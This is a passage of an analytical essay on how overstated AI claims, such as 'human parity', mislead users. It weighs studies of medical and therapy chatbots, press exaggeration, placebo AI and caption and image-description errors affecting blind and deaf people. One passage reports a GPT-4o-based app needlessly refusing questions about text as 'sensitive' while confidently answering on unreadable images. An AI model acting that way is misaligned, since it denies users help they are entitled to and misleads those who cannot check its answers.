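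Real patients might do better than the participants, who were acting out a written scenario. Someone with gallstones can feel where the pain is and doesn't have to remember it from a description. But she may also be frightened, and without a written scenario she has to work out for herself which of her symptoms matter.

Bean and colleagues made stronger claims on the project's website than in their paper. They wrote that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The control group was better at naming conditions, which supports the second claim, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which is the decision that affects a patient's health. The experiment also tested three models from 2024, so it cannot show that chatbots are "still" terrible doctors in 2026. Someone with no doctor to ask who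 stops using a current chatbot because of that claim could lose something useful.

Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. A model that asks where the pain is before it suggests anything would recover part of what the participants left out, and MAI-DxO's success depends on asking good questions. A higher exam score will not solve the separate problem of getting the answer back to the user. The Boston study should provide better evidence on how well a model gets information from patients, since the patients themselves will be answering its questions. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, wants developers to test their systems on a wide range of real users before release, as drug companies must do with medicines (quoted in mivision). Morris made the same comparison with medicines when discussing advertising.

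### Doctors with a chatbot

The evidence is mixed on whether these systems help doctors, who know which details matter and can judge the reply. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. So a lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain the gap between a model's score and its user's result. A later randomised trial found a modest improvement in tasks where doctors had to decide how to care for a patient.

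A larger test with real patients was more encouraging. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and displays a warning if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

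The tool used GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford experiment, so a better model cannot explain the better result. The clinician did not have to think of a question or decide what to include, because the tool worked from notes she was already writing, and it interrupted her only when it flagged a possible problem. She also had the training to judge whether the warning made sense. The benefit to patients is less clear. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

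### A therapy chatbot and a waiting list

A therapy chatbot is meant to treat people through conversation, so researchers have to test it by measuring whether people feel better, not by marking its answer to a list of symptoms. They also have to decide whom to compare those people with.

Researchers at Dartmouth College did this with Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had built. In March 2025, they reported that symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in people with depression, and said the improvements were comparable to those reported for traditional outpatient therapy. This is a human parity claim, although a more careful one than Babylon's.

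*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half of them used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list, so the trial did not compare the chatbot with therapists. After eight weeks, people with depression who had used Therabot had improved by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point questionnaire, compared with 4.2 points for those on the waiting list.

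Therabot therefore accounts for 3.7 points, a little under half of the improvement behind the 51% figure. People often seek help when they are at their worst, and many would have felt somewhat better two months later anyway. The same is true of people who see a therapist, so the comparison with outpatient therapy is not absurd. But it compares Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill at the start. To show parity, the researchers would have had to assign some of the 210 participants to a therapist.

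The trial also tested the chatbot with staff supervision. Staff monitored the conversations and contacted participants who seemed to be at risk or had received an inappropriate reply from Therabot. Heinz said at the time that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. A company that sold a similar chatbot without the staff could not rely on this trial to show that its product was safe.

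For many people, though, the waiting list is the right comparison, because therapists are scarce and expensive. The trial directly tests whether the chatbot is better than nothing, and the results are fairly hopeful, provided that somebody is monitoring the conversation.

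## Experiments on how people read claims about AI

Few people will read the papers on MAI-DxO or Therabot. More will see a headline, form an idea of what the system can do, and perhaps try it. Morris's warning about "human parity" assumed that lay people would apply the result of one test far too widely. Researchers have tested parts of this process, usually one at a time and mostly on people with no particular need for the technology.

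### Press releases and news

The best evidence on how research turns into news comes from health. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying a result from animals or cells to people.

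| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues also give these differences as odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 86% corresponds to odds of about 6 and 10% to odds of about 0.11. Exaggeration was about nine times as common where the odds ratio was 56, which readers could mistake for 56 times as common.

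Multiplying the rates by the number of stories suggests that about three quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed a press release that already contained it. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, and press officers and journalists may do so independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases for science news, so the releases probably were the cause in most cases.

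Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration helps press releases get into the news. At least one news story followed 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, so there may be a small benefit that the study was too small to confirm. Releases that included a caveat about cause and effect did no worse than the others, though there were few of them.

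The habit of overstating causes in press releases may be fairly easy to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* compared releases from before and after Sumner's widely publicised paper and found that the share overstating a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. However, both figures are uncertain enough that the fall could be a natural fluctuation, and the news stories did not improve significantly.

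The coverage of Microsoft's claims followed a pattern similar to that of health news. Some of Microsoft's own announcements overstated its captioning and speech results, while SiliconANGLE itself added the prediction about the end of stenographers. Technology companies, unlike universities, have a product to sell, and AI news may differ from health news. If the two work the same way, though, more accurate company announcements would prevent much of the misreporting, but not all of it.

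### From one ability to another

Even if a headline is accurate, readers have to guess what else the system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. They showed participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Then they revealed how the model had answered a different question and let participants revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

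For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. They evidently don't assume that a model that can do one thing can do everything, which counts somewhat against Morris's prediction. But they did generalise between questions that seemed related, and models did not always perform as people expected. After seeing that a model had correctly worked out an economic quantity, some participants became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model, Llama-2 70B, got the arithmetic wrong.

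Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain how a better model can serve people worse. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind.

Suppose a user has three kinds of questions, ten of each. She soon sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. The stronger model impresses her with its advanced calculus, so she gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful to her. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, she is better off with the weaker model, even though the stronger one can answer every question the weaker one can, and more.

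The cost of mistakes also determines how confident she should be before using a model. If a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one costs α, she gains on average only if the chance of a right answer is at least

α / (1 + α)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, relying on a system's answers is worthwhile only when more than 50% of them are right. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. Someone asking which tablets to take is much closer to the second case.

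Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched their performance, with more weight on mistakes as α increased.

| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, a small model | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold. The paper's conclusion that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences is based on this result. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and a program trained on the survey answers estimated the beliefs behind them. The models are also old now.

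The low scores in the last column are more worrying than the ranking. At that threshold, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is roughly how much people would doubt an answer that turns out to be wrong. A score of 0.38 means they would give a wrong answer about a 60% chance of being right, and this was true of all eight models. Newer models give fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to predict.

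### Descriptions and what people do next

How a system is described can change how people judge it, even while they are using it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and then rated it. Beforehand, the researchers told a third of them that the chatbot cared about their well-being, a third that it was manipulative and a third that it had no motives. About half the participants talked to GPT-3, a large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

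People who had been told that GPT-3 was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.59 in the neutral group and 3.81 among those told that it was manipulative. The highest and lowest averages differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a description of a sentence or two. The first group also thought more highly of GPT-3's mental health advice. The descriptions made almost no difference for ELIZA, whose trustworthiness all three groups rated at about 2. People apparently believe a flattering description only when the system is reasonably good, so overstatement may become more effective as the technology improves.

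People believed good claims about the chatbot more readily than bad ones. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who heard that it was caring believed this, compared with 44% of those who heard that it was manipulative. The article also describes a feedback loop in which conversations grew more positive when users thought the chatbot cared. The supplementary data support this only weakly, since these users' own messages did not become measurably more positive. Conversations became more negative among users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, but an unpleasant conversation could also have caused that belief.

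While Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied the chatbot's supposed motives, other researchers have varied an AI system's supposed abilities, using the idea of a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave everyone the same 20 word puzzles. They told some participants that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and others that an AI would adjust it after reading their heart rate and expression through a webcam. They told a control group that the difficulty would not be adjusted, which was true for everyone.

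The effects among the 255 people analysed were small and rather surprising. Those who thought the difficulty depended on their mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than the control group (r = 0.24, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 the largest possible), and still rated it higher afterwards (r = 0.17). The webcam AI, which sounds much more impressive, had no significant effect on either rating.

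In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft and colleagues (2023) described a sham AI negatively as well as positively. Participants expected it to help in both cases. A company's discouraging description of its AI may therefore do little to lower unrealistic expectations.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) is a placebo study of the computer mouse, a product that companies already sell with AI labels. In the study, 28 students used the same ordinary mouse in three rounds. In one round they knew it was ordinary, in another they thought AI was predicting their movements, and in another they thought AI was also using a sensor under their other hand.

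| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Usability rating afterwards (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

The labels raised expectations by about two points but had no detectable effect on performance. The usability ratings did not differ reliably either, although a study of 28 people could easily miss a small difference. Yet in interviews, most participants said they had noticed the AI helping, and some found the mouse "smoother" or "faster". Nobody suspected that there was no AI. Sincere praise from customers, including the satisfied customers accessiBe points to, is therefore weak evidence that an AI product works.

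### A direct test of overselling

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to Morris's concern, tested what happens when people use a real AI model described as better or worse than it is. Each of the 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to write an outreach message, generate an image and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they saw a web page that gave the name of their model and ratings of its abilities. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw the page for a better model and a third saw the page for a worse one.

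Before using the model, the oversold group rated it higher than the undersold group did, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use and by 0.66 for intelligence. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. Changes in people's ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, not on the quality of what they had produced.

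The timing of the first questionnaire is somewhat uncertain. The paper generally places it after the web page, but one sentence about the procedure places it before. If that sentence is right, the page can't explain the initial difference between the groups.

In the acronym task, the oversold group also sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were about twice as close to the model's own wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description, but the models may be part of the reason. Nobody could oversell the best models or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold group used one of the weakest models, while two thirds of the undersold group used one of the strongest. People may send more messages because the model keeps giving them poor answers.

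The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, but the choice of model did. Morabito and colleagues explain that in their tasks the model produced much the same output however much people trusted it. That is reassuring for someone writing an outreach message, but less so for someone deciding whether to accept an AI's reading of a medicine label, because trust then directly affects whether the decision is right.

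None of these experiments tested the phrase "human parity" or specifically recruited disabled people. MacLeod and colleagues did test blind readers, but they varied how certain a caption sounded, not what a company claimed about its product. It is reasonable to expect from this evidence that a parity claim will raise a new user's hopes and that some of the effect will last beyond first use. But the experiments don't show how much stronger the effect would be for "as well as a person" than for an ordinary test score.

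A direct test would be simple to design, but finding enough participants would be harder. Researchers could give blind participants the same description app, tell half of them that it is as good as a sighted person and the other half what it scored and on which photographs, and count how often each group accepts a wrong description. If the parity claim raised the share of wrong descriptions that people accept from 50% to 60%, and each person judged just one, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, Garg and colleagues' survey of blind AI users had 86 respondents. The study would be much more practical if each participant judged many descriptions.

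### Knowledge of AI and the wish to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in most of their seven studies that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. In a survey of 301 people, 64% predicted that those with more knowledge would want to use it more.

In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how much of their written assignments they would leave to a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students who scored ten points lower on the test were, on average, half a point higher on this scale. Knowledge of AI explained about 5% of the variation between students. In three other studies, with between 401 and 1,006 people each, it explained from about 0.5% to 10%. A person's score on such a test is therefore a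 poor guide to whether they will want to use AI.

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems more magical to them. This would explain why the pattern depended on the task. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seemed to call for something distinctly human, such as a sense of humour, but people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that called for something like calculation. Most human parity claims are about abilities of the first kind, or at least sound as if they are. The claim that a system "understands a conversation as well as a person does" is more likely to inspire awe than a word error rate. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from advertising AI as magical.

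*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) challenges one of the studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool and averaged the answers. When Inouzhe Valdes analyzed each kind of tool separately, the link between low knowledge and use was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and appeared or disappeared depending on which other factors he took into account.

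Most people had never used the four less familiar kinds of tool, which included health apps, so the result is mainly about who had tried them at all. The reanalysis suggests that people who know little about AI are more willing to try new kinds of AI product, when they have the least experience to help them judge an advertisement. It doesn't affect the other six studies.

### Expecting too little

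People can want to use AI without overestimating it. In a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared its effects more, but were slightly more interested in using it. Morris's picture of the credulous lay reader is therefore too simple. Someone may be fascinated by a product, doubt that AI in general is much good, and have no accurate idea of what the product can do.

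Low expectations may also be easier to create than high ones. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people rated the model's intelligence before using it, and the average out of 7 was 5.33 for those who saw an accurate page, 5.46 for the oversold group and 4.79 for the undersold group. Underselling therefore shifted the rating about four times as far as overselling did. The ratings of usefulness don't show this pattern, and the doubt about the questionnaire's timing applies here too. Undersold users raised their ratings after trying the model, but the deaf participant who had never tried a voice assistant had no such experience to learn from.

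A single mistake can have a similar effect. Vafa and colleagues' program predicted that people would change their estimate of a model 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If a model failed an easy question, people tended to assume that it would fail harder ones. This assumption is sensible for a human expert but less so for an AI model, which often fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. Someone who sees automatic captions get a simple greeting wrong may therefore give up on software that would have captioned the lecture well.

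None of these studies measured whether the public expects too much or too little of AI. The answer probably differs by ability, and it must also change quickly. Someone who last tried automatic captions in 2020 may remember them accurately and still badly underestimate current ones.

### Warnings and expressions of doubt

If people misjudge what AI can do, the system could help by indicating when it might be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with short explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

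Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally can't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at identifying right answers.

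The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". People became less confident as the wording became more doubtful. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they could better tell which answers were wrong. The researchers found this by selecting the cases where wording and probability happened to match, not by running another experiment. Such a warning is much more specific than a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes.

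General warnings seem to do less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people received an AI's advice while solving logic problems and estimating numbers from pictures. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that only implied the answer. The warnings changed people's awareness more than their behaviour. Measures that made the advice harder to use could reduce people's reliance on it, but did not help them distinguish good advice from bad. A blind person might therefore ignore correct descriptions as often as incorrect ones.

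In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and even the more specific warnings, worded to match the model's confidence, did not make these answers more accurate. Most participants were not experts and had no other source of information. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They might have done better if they had been able to ask someone.

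## Why the same overstatement costs some users more

Suppose a sighted man and a blind woman both believe an advertisement's false claim that an app reads medicine labels "as well as a person". Only he can check the app's output by looking at the label. Morris observed that many disabled people have to rely on an AI system's output without being able to verify it. How much more an overstated claim harms them depends on a few quantities, some of which researchers have measured.

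### From a claim to a harm

The harm a person can expect from using the app over a year, say, is

harm = n × e × (1 − d) × c

where n is the number of readings she relies on, e is the share of readings that are wrong, d is the share of wrong readings she catches before acting on them, and c is the average cost of one she doesn't catch. An overstated claim leaves the app itself unchanged, but it can raise n, if she starts using the app for more things, and lower d, if she stops checking.

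| | Sighted man, clear photograph | Blind woman, flawed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that are wrong (e) | 2% | 25% |
| Wrong readings caught (d) | 90% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 readings | 2 | 125 |

The error rates are for the best model Garg and colleagues tested on household products. The 50% comes from *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), which tested an app on groceries with only 12 blind and low-vision participants. The 90% for the sighted man is a guess.

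On these figures, the blind woman acts on about 60 times as many wrong readings as the sighted man. The quality of the photograph accounts for a factor of 12.5 and the difficulty of checking for a factor of five, so even with a photograph as clear as his, she would still act on five times as many wrong readings.

The real ratio could be quite different. Garg and colleagues' test was about identifying products, not reading doses, and many photographs taken by blind people are clear. But the test left out pictures that people could not make out, and Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 photographs of medicine packages were legible. Sighted people also get labels wrong. People misunderstand half of medication labels, often because of low literacy, poor sight or cognitive impairment, according to *ClereMed* (Grindrod, Gates and colleagues, 2014). If the sighted man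 caught only half of the app's mistakes, the ratio would fall from about 60 to 12.5.

An error rate of 25% is plausible for printed text, at least with a model from 2024. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's opening one-sentence descriptions contained no false information 92% of the time. But when people asked about text in a photograph, the answers to 54 of 156 questions contained something false. Some of these errors were in medicine doses, such as 100 mg confused with 200 mg.

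Participants nevertheless gave the app one of the two lowest trust ratings in only about 6% of their completed entries. These low ratings typically came from people who had found out at once that the answer was wrong. When one man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, the app told him it didn't, but a friend who was with him could see the mould. Participants with no friend nearby presumably gave good ratings to some answers that were just as wrong.

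Results can differ a lot when a professional holds the camera. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, pharmacists wearing smart glasses filmed simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and Google's Gemini recorded 99% of the dosing directions correctly. The researchers had also refined the model's instructions on practice recordings, so the camerawork is only one of the differences. A hospital that saw only the 99% figure would have little idea how well a blind patient could use such a model in her kitchen.

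Researchers know least about c, the harm caused by an uncaught error. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models read handwritten Indian prescriptions. They point out that the usual accuracy figure counts inventing a drug and misreading a legible dose equally, although the two errors pose very different risks. They scored models on four separate measures, and no model was best on all four. The review *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* found that studies of tools for patients measured how well the tools recognized medication, not what happened to the patients.

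Making errors easier to catch could help users as much as making the AI more accurate. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, another review, describes containers with Braille labels, chips that let a device read the label aloud, and plastic rings that let people tell bottles of eye drops apart by touch. (It found only seven eligible studies.) If such aids raised the blind woman's catch rate from 50% to 90%, her uncaught errors would fall from 125 to 25 per 1,000, the same improvement as cutting the app's error rate from 25% to 5%.

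### Why the claim affects one reader and not the other

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people subconsciously weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. Suppose that a check costs k and always exposes a mistake. It is then worth checking whenever

e × c > k

where e is now the error rate the user believes in.

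The blind woman may have to phone the pharmacy to check a reading. Suppose the call is 1 unit of trouble for her and taking the wrong tablets is 20. She should then phone whenever she thinks the app is wrong more than 5% of the time. If she knew the true error rate was 25%, she would phone. If the advertisement convinces her that it is 2%, she won't, and her expected loss per reading rises from 1 to 5. The sighted man can check with a glance, which is perhaps 0.01 units of trouble, so he would check whether he believed the rate was 2% or 25%.

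These figures are invented, and people don't do this calculation in practice. But the example suggests that an overstated claim does the most damage when a mistake would be bad enough to hurt her but not so bad that she would always check. With a very dangerous medicine, she would probably phone to check, whatever claim she had read, and a mistake about a tin of soup hardly matters.

### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

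Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 American adults who use AI, 1,070 of them disabled. It asked users of image descriptions and captions whether the AI had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder, according to the first report on the survey, *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026). Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) then analysed these answers more closely in *Innovation for Access*, after removing people whose other answers showed they didn't use the technology.

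| | Users | Reported a harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Image descriptions** | | |
| Blind or low vision | 290 | 61 (21%) |
| Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 (8%) |
| Not disabled | 164 | 15 (9%) |
| **Captions** | | |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 (24%) |
| Hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 (12%) |
| Not disabled | 315 | 14 (4%) |

(Hanuschock and Silverman print 15% for the hearing disabled caption users, but 57 out of 473 is 12%. Their 9% for sighted disabled users should likewise be 8%.)

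As the argument predicts, blind and low-vision users reported harm from image descriptions more than twice as often as sighted users, a difference much too large to be chance. Sighted people with other disabilities reported harm no more often than nondisabled people, so the gap is related to sight rather than to disability in general.

The difference in harm could reflect how often people use the descriptions. Of the blind and low-vision users, 51% used them at least daily, compared with 9% of the sighted users. If "weekly" means once a week and "less than weekly" means once a month, blind users got descriptions nearly four times as often as sighted users. This estimate is rough, partly because the published percentages for sighted users add up to 110%. But it suggests that harm per description may be no more common for blind users than for sighted ones.

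Frequency of use (n in the formula) is also part of the argument, because people who can't see a label have more reason to ask about it. The survey therefore supports the conclusion that blind users suffer more harm overall, but not that they suffer more from each description they use.

The survey may also understate the difference, because people can report only the mistakes they discovered, and a blind user is less likely to discover them. Some of the reported mistakes did no lasting damage because the user caught them. One participant asked an AI about the directions on a tube of ointment and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. Another checked an AI's reading of tax forms with a human and avoided serious filing errors.

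The caption results are harder to interpret. The sample included only 54 deaf and hard of hearing users, so the true share who had experienced harm could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 37%. They reported harm 12 percentage points more often than disabled users who can hear, but the real difference could be as small as 2 points or as large as 25. Disabled users who can hear also reported harm nearly three times as often as nondisabled users, which hearing loss can't explain. They may use captions for more important things, or have conditions that make speech difficult to process.

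A single mistake can be serious. One caption user got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, and another wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog. Literally."

Disabled users rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated captions as less accurate. In the August figures, 59% of disabled users called descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. For captions, the figures were 50% and 59%. Silverman and colleagues took this to suggest that disabled people are better at detecting mistakes in captions than in image descriptions.

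That may be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. About 90% of the disabled caption users could hear, so we can learn very little from their ratings about what deaf people notice. Most of the disabled people who used image descriptions were blind or had low vision. They may have rated the descriptions highly because they couldn't see the mistakes, but also because they were more skilled with the apps or were comparing the descriptions with having none.

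The survey had no questions about what people had read or heard about the products, so it can't show that claims caused any of the harm. The evidence for that link comes from the experiments on overselling. About 72% of the survey's participants had at least a bachelor's degree, roughly twice the share among American adults, and people with less education may have had different experiences.

### Costs outside the formula

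The formula assumes that the person who believes the claim is the one harmed by it. Often, though, an employer or a public body believes the claim and withdraws a human service that other people depend on, as in the disputes over captioners and relay operators.

RNID's *Access to Work* (2026) describes how this can happen in Britain. RNID, a charity for deaf people, and the campaign group DeafATW surveyed 358 deaf and deafblind people and people with hearing loss who had dealt with Access to Work, a government scheme that pays for support such as interpreters. In some cases, the scheme offered AI captions as a cheaper substitute for a human captioner or notetaker. RNID doesn't say how many, though 8% of respondents said they had been offered irrelevant support of some kind. More than a third of those renewing an award said the scheme had cut it even though their needs hadn't changed. The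 scheme says this is because it now applies its existing guidance more consistently, and the survey doesn't link the cuts to AI.

Losing the human service makes the other problems worse. A deaf employee without an interpreter or captioner has to use automatic captions more often, which raises n, and no longer has anyone to tell her when they are wrong, which lowers d.

A user who depends on the system may also get the blame when it fails. One of RNID's respondents, whose main language was British Sign Language, took a training course with speech-to-text on a laptop instead of an interpreter. The trainer stood too far from the microphone and didn't understand why he needed to use it. She only just passed. A colleague she managed scored 100% and was promoted over her. Her employer could see her score, but not how much of the course she had missed.

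People can also have to do extra work to make the technology succeed. Silverman and colleagues report that some users of voice assistants faked an accent to be understood. A blind participant said their app kept warning of poor light when they were sure there was enough. An employer who believes that software works as well as a person may naturally assume that someone who has trouble with it is using it wrongly.

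The disappointment Morris worried about is harder to measure. The American Foundation for the Blind says AI "promises the moon" to disabled people, but it didn't ask in its survey whether anyone had felt let down. The AppleVis members who searched ChatGPT for a live video button that wasn't there yet were clearly disappointed. How common such disappointment is, and how long it lasts, is unknown.

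### Objections to protecting people from claims

Disabled people might reasonably find this argument insulting, because "sensitive population" can sound like a polite term for people who believe whatever they read. Tang and colleagues object that AI developers often treat disabled people as "passive objects of protection", who supply data or comments but have little say in important decisions. They point out that blind people often interpret an AI's description in light of what they are doing, such as looking for a particular photograph, rather than assuming it is correct.

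The blind woman catches a smaller share of errors because she can't see the label, not because she is gullible. Sighted people also do badly when they lose access to the original or the output. Hong and Kacorri cite an experiment with 12 blind and 12 sighted people in which users overlooked more than half of speech recognition errors when they had no visual cues.

It can also be reasonable to choose an AI that makes mistakes over a person who makes fewer. In the American survey, 60% of image description users said they would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the image. If the tool shared the image with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI, compared with 28% of nondisabled users. Users' preferences depended on how the tool handled the image, and disabled users were more cautious about sharing it.

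A blind man with an embarrassing condition may well prefer an app that has a one-in-four chance of misreading his medicine label to asking his neighbour to read it. That is his decision, but he can make it properly only if he knows the risk, and a claim of human parity hides it from him. His right to decide is therefore a reason both to insist on accurate claims and not to take the app away.

Withholding information can also do harm. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, the app declined to answer 28 of the 156 questions about text, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. It was inconsistent, refusing to tell one participant about someone's gender or eye colour but reading out another participant's letter in full, including details of his salary. It also gave confident answers when text was unreadable, which would have been a good reason to decline. A person who can't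 get an app to read a private letter may have to show it to someone else, and so lose the privacy the refusal was presumably meant to protect.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that many language researchers were now making AI seem worse than it was. A 2017 study had fooled the best reading systems by automatically adding distracting sentences to the paragraphs in SQuAD, the benchmark behind Microsoft's reading claim. The best system scored 39 out of 100 on this harder version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, but later papers still cited the original study as evidence about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none looked at a model released after summer 2019. He still accepted that hype was a real problem, and gave Microsoft's 2018 translation paper as an especially clear example.

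Some researchers may understate what AI can do for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to show that their new method solves a problem. Bowman was more concerned about those who do it to discourage harmful uses, because he expected this to backfire. If a company sees that a system works for its own purposes, it will stop listening to critics who said it didn't, even when they are right that the system harms someone else. He also feared that people who underestimate AI would be unprepared for much more powerful systems, whose effects could be catastrophic.

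His point about companies applies closely to captions. A hearing manager who sees good captions in a quiet meeting may dismiss a deaf employee's complaint about a noisy one, especially if campaigners have told him that captions never work. RNID risks this when it writes that technology cannot replace human interpreters. Its list of things that cause problems for captions, such as strong accents, specialist vocabulary and several people sharing a microphone, is easier to defend because a manager can check each one.

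Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. None of the tests behind the medicine-label example was designed to trick a model, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Hong and Kacorri built their app for the experiment. The figure of 125 uncaught errors per 1,000 readings is therefore probably too high for an app that someone downloads today. If a newer model misread only 2.5% of flawed photographs, about 12 errors per 1,000 would go uncaught, or 25 if the blind woman trusted it so completely that she never checked. Critics of hype should admit that a large improvement in accuracy can make up for a lot of misplaced trust.

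### Who should do what

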